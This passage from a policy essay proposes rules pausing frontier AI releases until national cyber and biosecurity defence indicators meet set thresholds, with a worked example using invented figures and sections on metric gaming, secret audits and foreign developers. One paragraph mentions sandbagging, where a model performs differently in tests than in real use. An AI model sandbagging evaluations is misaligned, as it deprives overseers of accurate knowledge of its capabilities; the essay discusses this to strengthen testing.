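None of the six values is good enough today to decide whether a new AI model should go ahead. Governments could first publish the indicators for a year without attaching consequences to them. For software, researchers could check whether operators that patch faster suffer fewer serious break-ins. If they don't, patching time would be as poor a guide as the health-security scores were.

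### A rule from start to finish

IFP's conditional pacing would begin when automated AI research crossed a set threshold. A hypothetical rule for software could add a condition based on the state of cyber defences.

CAISI would test each new frontier model on a simulated company network with human and AI defenders. The rule would apply to any model that broke in on at least half of its attempts with its safeguards switched off. Officials would then count the country as ready if patching time was 45 days or less and the repair rate was at least 75%.

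If either indicator missed its threshold, the developer could not release the model to the public, and no developer could begin a training run that used more computing power than that model's training had. Vetted defenders would keep access to the model, and existing products would stay on sale. The limits would end once both indicators had met their thresholds for two months in a row. They would also expire after 12 months unless legislators voted to renew them.

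Suppose a model triggers the rule on 1 March 2028. The figures in the table are invented.

| Measurement | Patching time | Repair rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 90 days | 40% | limits begin |
| July 2028 | 70 days | 58% | limits continue |
| October 2028 | 44 days | 71% | patching is fast enough, but repairs are not |
| December 2028 | 43 days | 77% | both indicators pass for the first time |
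| January 2029 | 41 days | 78% | limits end after ten months |

The repair rate responds slowly because it measures how many flaws maintainers fix within 90 days, which takes 90 days to find out. Hiring maintainers in March would hardly change the figure before summer. Governments would therefore do better to start paying for repairs as soon as forecasters expect a model to trigger the rule.

The 45-day threshold is a judgement, but the earlier model of tolerable harm helps in assessing it. If operators install patches at a steady rate, cutting patching time from 90 days to 45 halves the average time a device stays exposed after a patch comes out. If that halves the harm from attacks on known flaws, society could tolerate models twice as capable of such attacks. Faster patching doesn't protect against flaws that attackers find before defenders do, which is one reason for including the repair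 rate.

Biology would need a different rule. The trigger could be a randomised trial in which novices with the model complete a safe laboratory workflow at least twice as often as novices without it. The indicators could be a screening rate of 95% and 60 days of respirator supply. Making reusable respirators for all essential workers would take more than two years at the rate assumed earlier, so a 12-month limit would expire first unless most of the stock already existed. The rule would work only if governments began preparing well before a model triggered it.

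### Gaming the figures

A target can be worth having even though people often find ways to meet it without achieving its purpose. After England told hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, an unusual number of patients left the emergency department just before the deadline. Yet the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target cut deaths among affected patients by about 14%.

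Under the rule in the worked example, operators might remove hard-to-patch machines from their inventories, and maintainers might dismiss real flaws as harmless. AI companies could raise the repair rate by reporting fewer hard-to-fix flaws. An independent laboratory could prevent this by scanning a random selection of projects itself and deciding which findings count.

The test of the AI model can also be gamed. OpenAI warns in its framework of "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. Developers can also underestimate a model by accident. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. CAISI would have to run the tests itself, with the strongest tools an attacker might use, and assume the worst where the results were doubtful.

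Secret testing is the best protection against misleading measures of defensive readiness. In 2015, US officials posing as passengers got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners had passed their normal training. Inspectors could likewise test randomly chosen hospitals and DNA suppliers without warning. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to AI developers at random, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. The same method would suit hospitals and suppliers. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may prefer a figure that overstates readiness, so an independent auditor should be able to see the raw results.

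### Telling attackers where the gaps are

Officials could publish a single national figure for each indicator after a delay of a few months, and give detailed results only to the operator, its regulator and the auditor. The rule doesn't require a public list of hospitals that take a year to install patches, and such a list would be useful to criminals.

Publishing even a national figure can help attackers. If it shows that suppliers stop only 60% of test orders, an attacker learns that trying is worthwhile. But attackers can already scan the internet for unpatched computers, and officials can more easily ignore a bad figure when it is hidden from the public. The case for publishing depends on the indicator. Respirator supply and vaccine speed can be public because an attacker gains little from knowing them, whereas screening results may have to stay confidential until suppliers have fixed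 the worst gaps.

### Making developers wait for hospitals

AI companies would object that they can't make a hospital install its updates. The worked example therefore allows up to a tenth of devices to remain unpatched, and it includes an expiry date so that a few negligent operators can't hold up development indefinitely.

Developers can help strengthen defences while they wait. OpenAI sent proposed patches with its Linux findings, which should save maintainers time, and developers could pay for engineers to help hospitals. The rule would give them a commercial reason to help. Suppose each of four developers loses $100 million for every month the limits last, and a $240 million programme would end the limits a month sooner. No company would pay for the programme alone, because it would save only $100 million, but together the four would save $400 million. Each would still prefer the others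 to pay, so the government might have to collect the money through a levy.

This incentive could also tempt operators to delay. A hospital network that knew AI companies urgently needed it to install patches might hold out for a larger payment. Fixed grants, paid only after inspectors confirm the work, would reduce that temptation, and regulators could fine operators who refused the help.

### Developers outside the rule

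A national rule can't bind a foreign company that publishes its model for anyone to download. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months, one could match the restricted model before the ten months in the example are over. After that, keeping the American model from the public would do little to stop attackers and might deny small defenders a useful tool. The limit on release should therefore lapse when independent tests show that a comparable model is freely available.

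The limit on larger training runs could give foreign developers months to catch up. A government could shorten the limit if its own developers' lead became too small, or negotiate matching limits abroad. Without such an agreement, the extra time the rule can provide for strengthening defences depends on how much foreign progress relies on copying American models. Hospitals and software projects that improved their defences during the delay would still be better protected, including against models from developers who never agreed to the rule.
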